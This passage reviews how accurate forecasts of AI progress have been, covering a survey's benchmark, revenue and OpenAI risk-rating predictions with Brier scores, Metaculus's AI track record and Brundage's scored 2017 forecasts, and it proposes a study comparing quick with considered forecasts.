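The group did well on the benchmarks overall, though its forecasts were too low on three or four and too high on one. It underestimated the three companies' combined revenue by almost half, partly because the survey used an old starting figure. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and then grew 4.8 times. The fastest growth many of them had in mind, three times a year, would have taken it only to $19.2 billion.

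The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the contrast with the benchmarks fits the idea that people forecast best when they have a measured trend to extend.

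The forecasters in this survey already followed AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy over one year did not show whose timeline was better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the group's success in predicting benchmarks would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for about 2030, but someone can predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about how much those scores matter. The 2022 tournament's early results likewise could not settle the dates for advanced AI.

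Metaculus, where forecasters can read each other's comments and revise their forecasts, has a longer record on AI questions. Its own review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numeric or date answers, and finds that the crowd clearly beat naive baselines. An earlier analysis had given the crowd a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions, barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Metaculus objected that this analysis had used only a small subset of the questions.

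### Quick forecasts against considered ones

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored his own predictions about AI for a single year and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a series of numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a vague sense that a field was "hot". This is only a rough comparison of calculation with intuition, because he used them on different questions, and the ones with numbers to extend may have been easier.

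None of these studies scores the same people's quick and considered forecasts of the same distant events. Levermore scored quick answers, and Tetlock and colleagues more or less did too. Meng and colleagues compared experts with formulas, not with the same experts after a week's work. The laboratory experiments compared first and second guesses, but mostly about trivia. A survey could make the missing comparison by asking for a probability straight away, asking again after several days of research, and scoring both answers. If it used milestones like those in the 2016 survey, some results would be available within five years.
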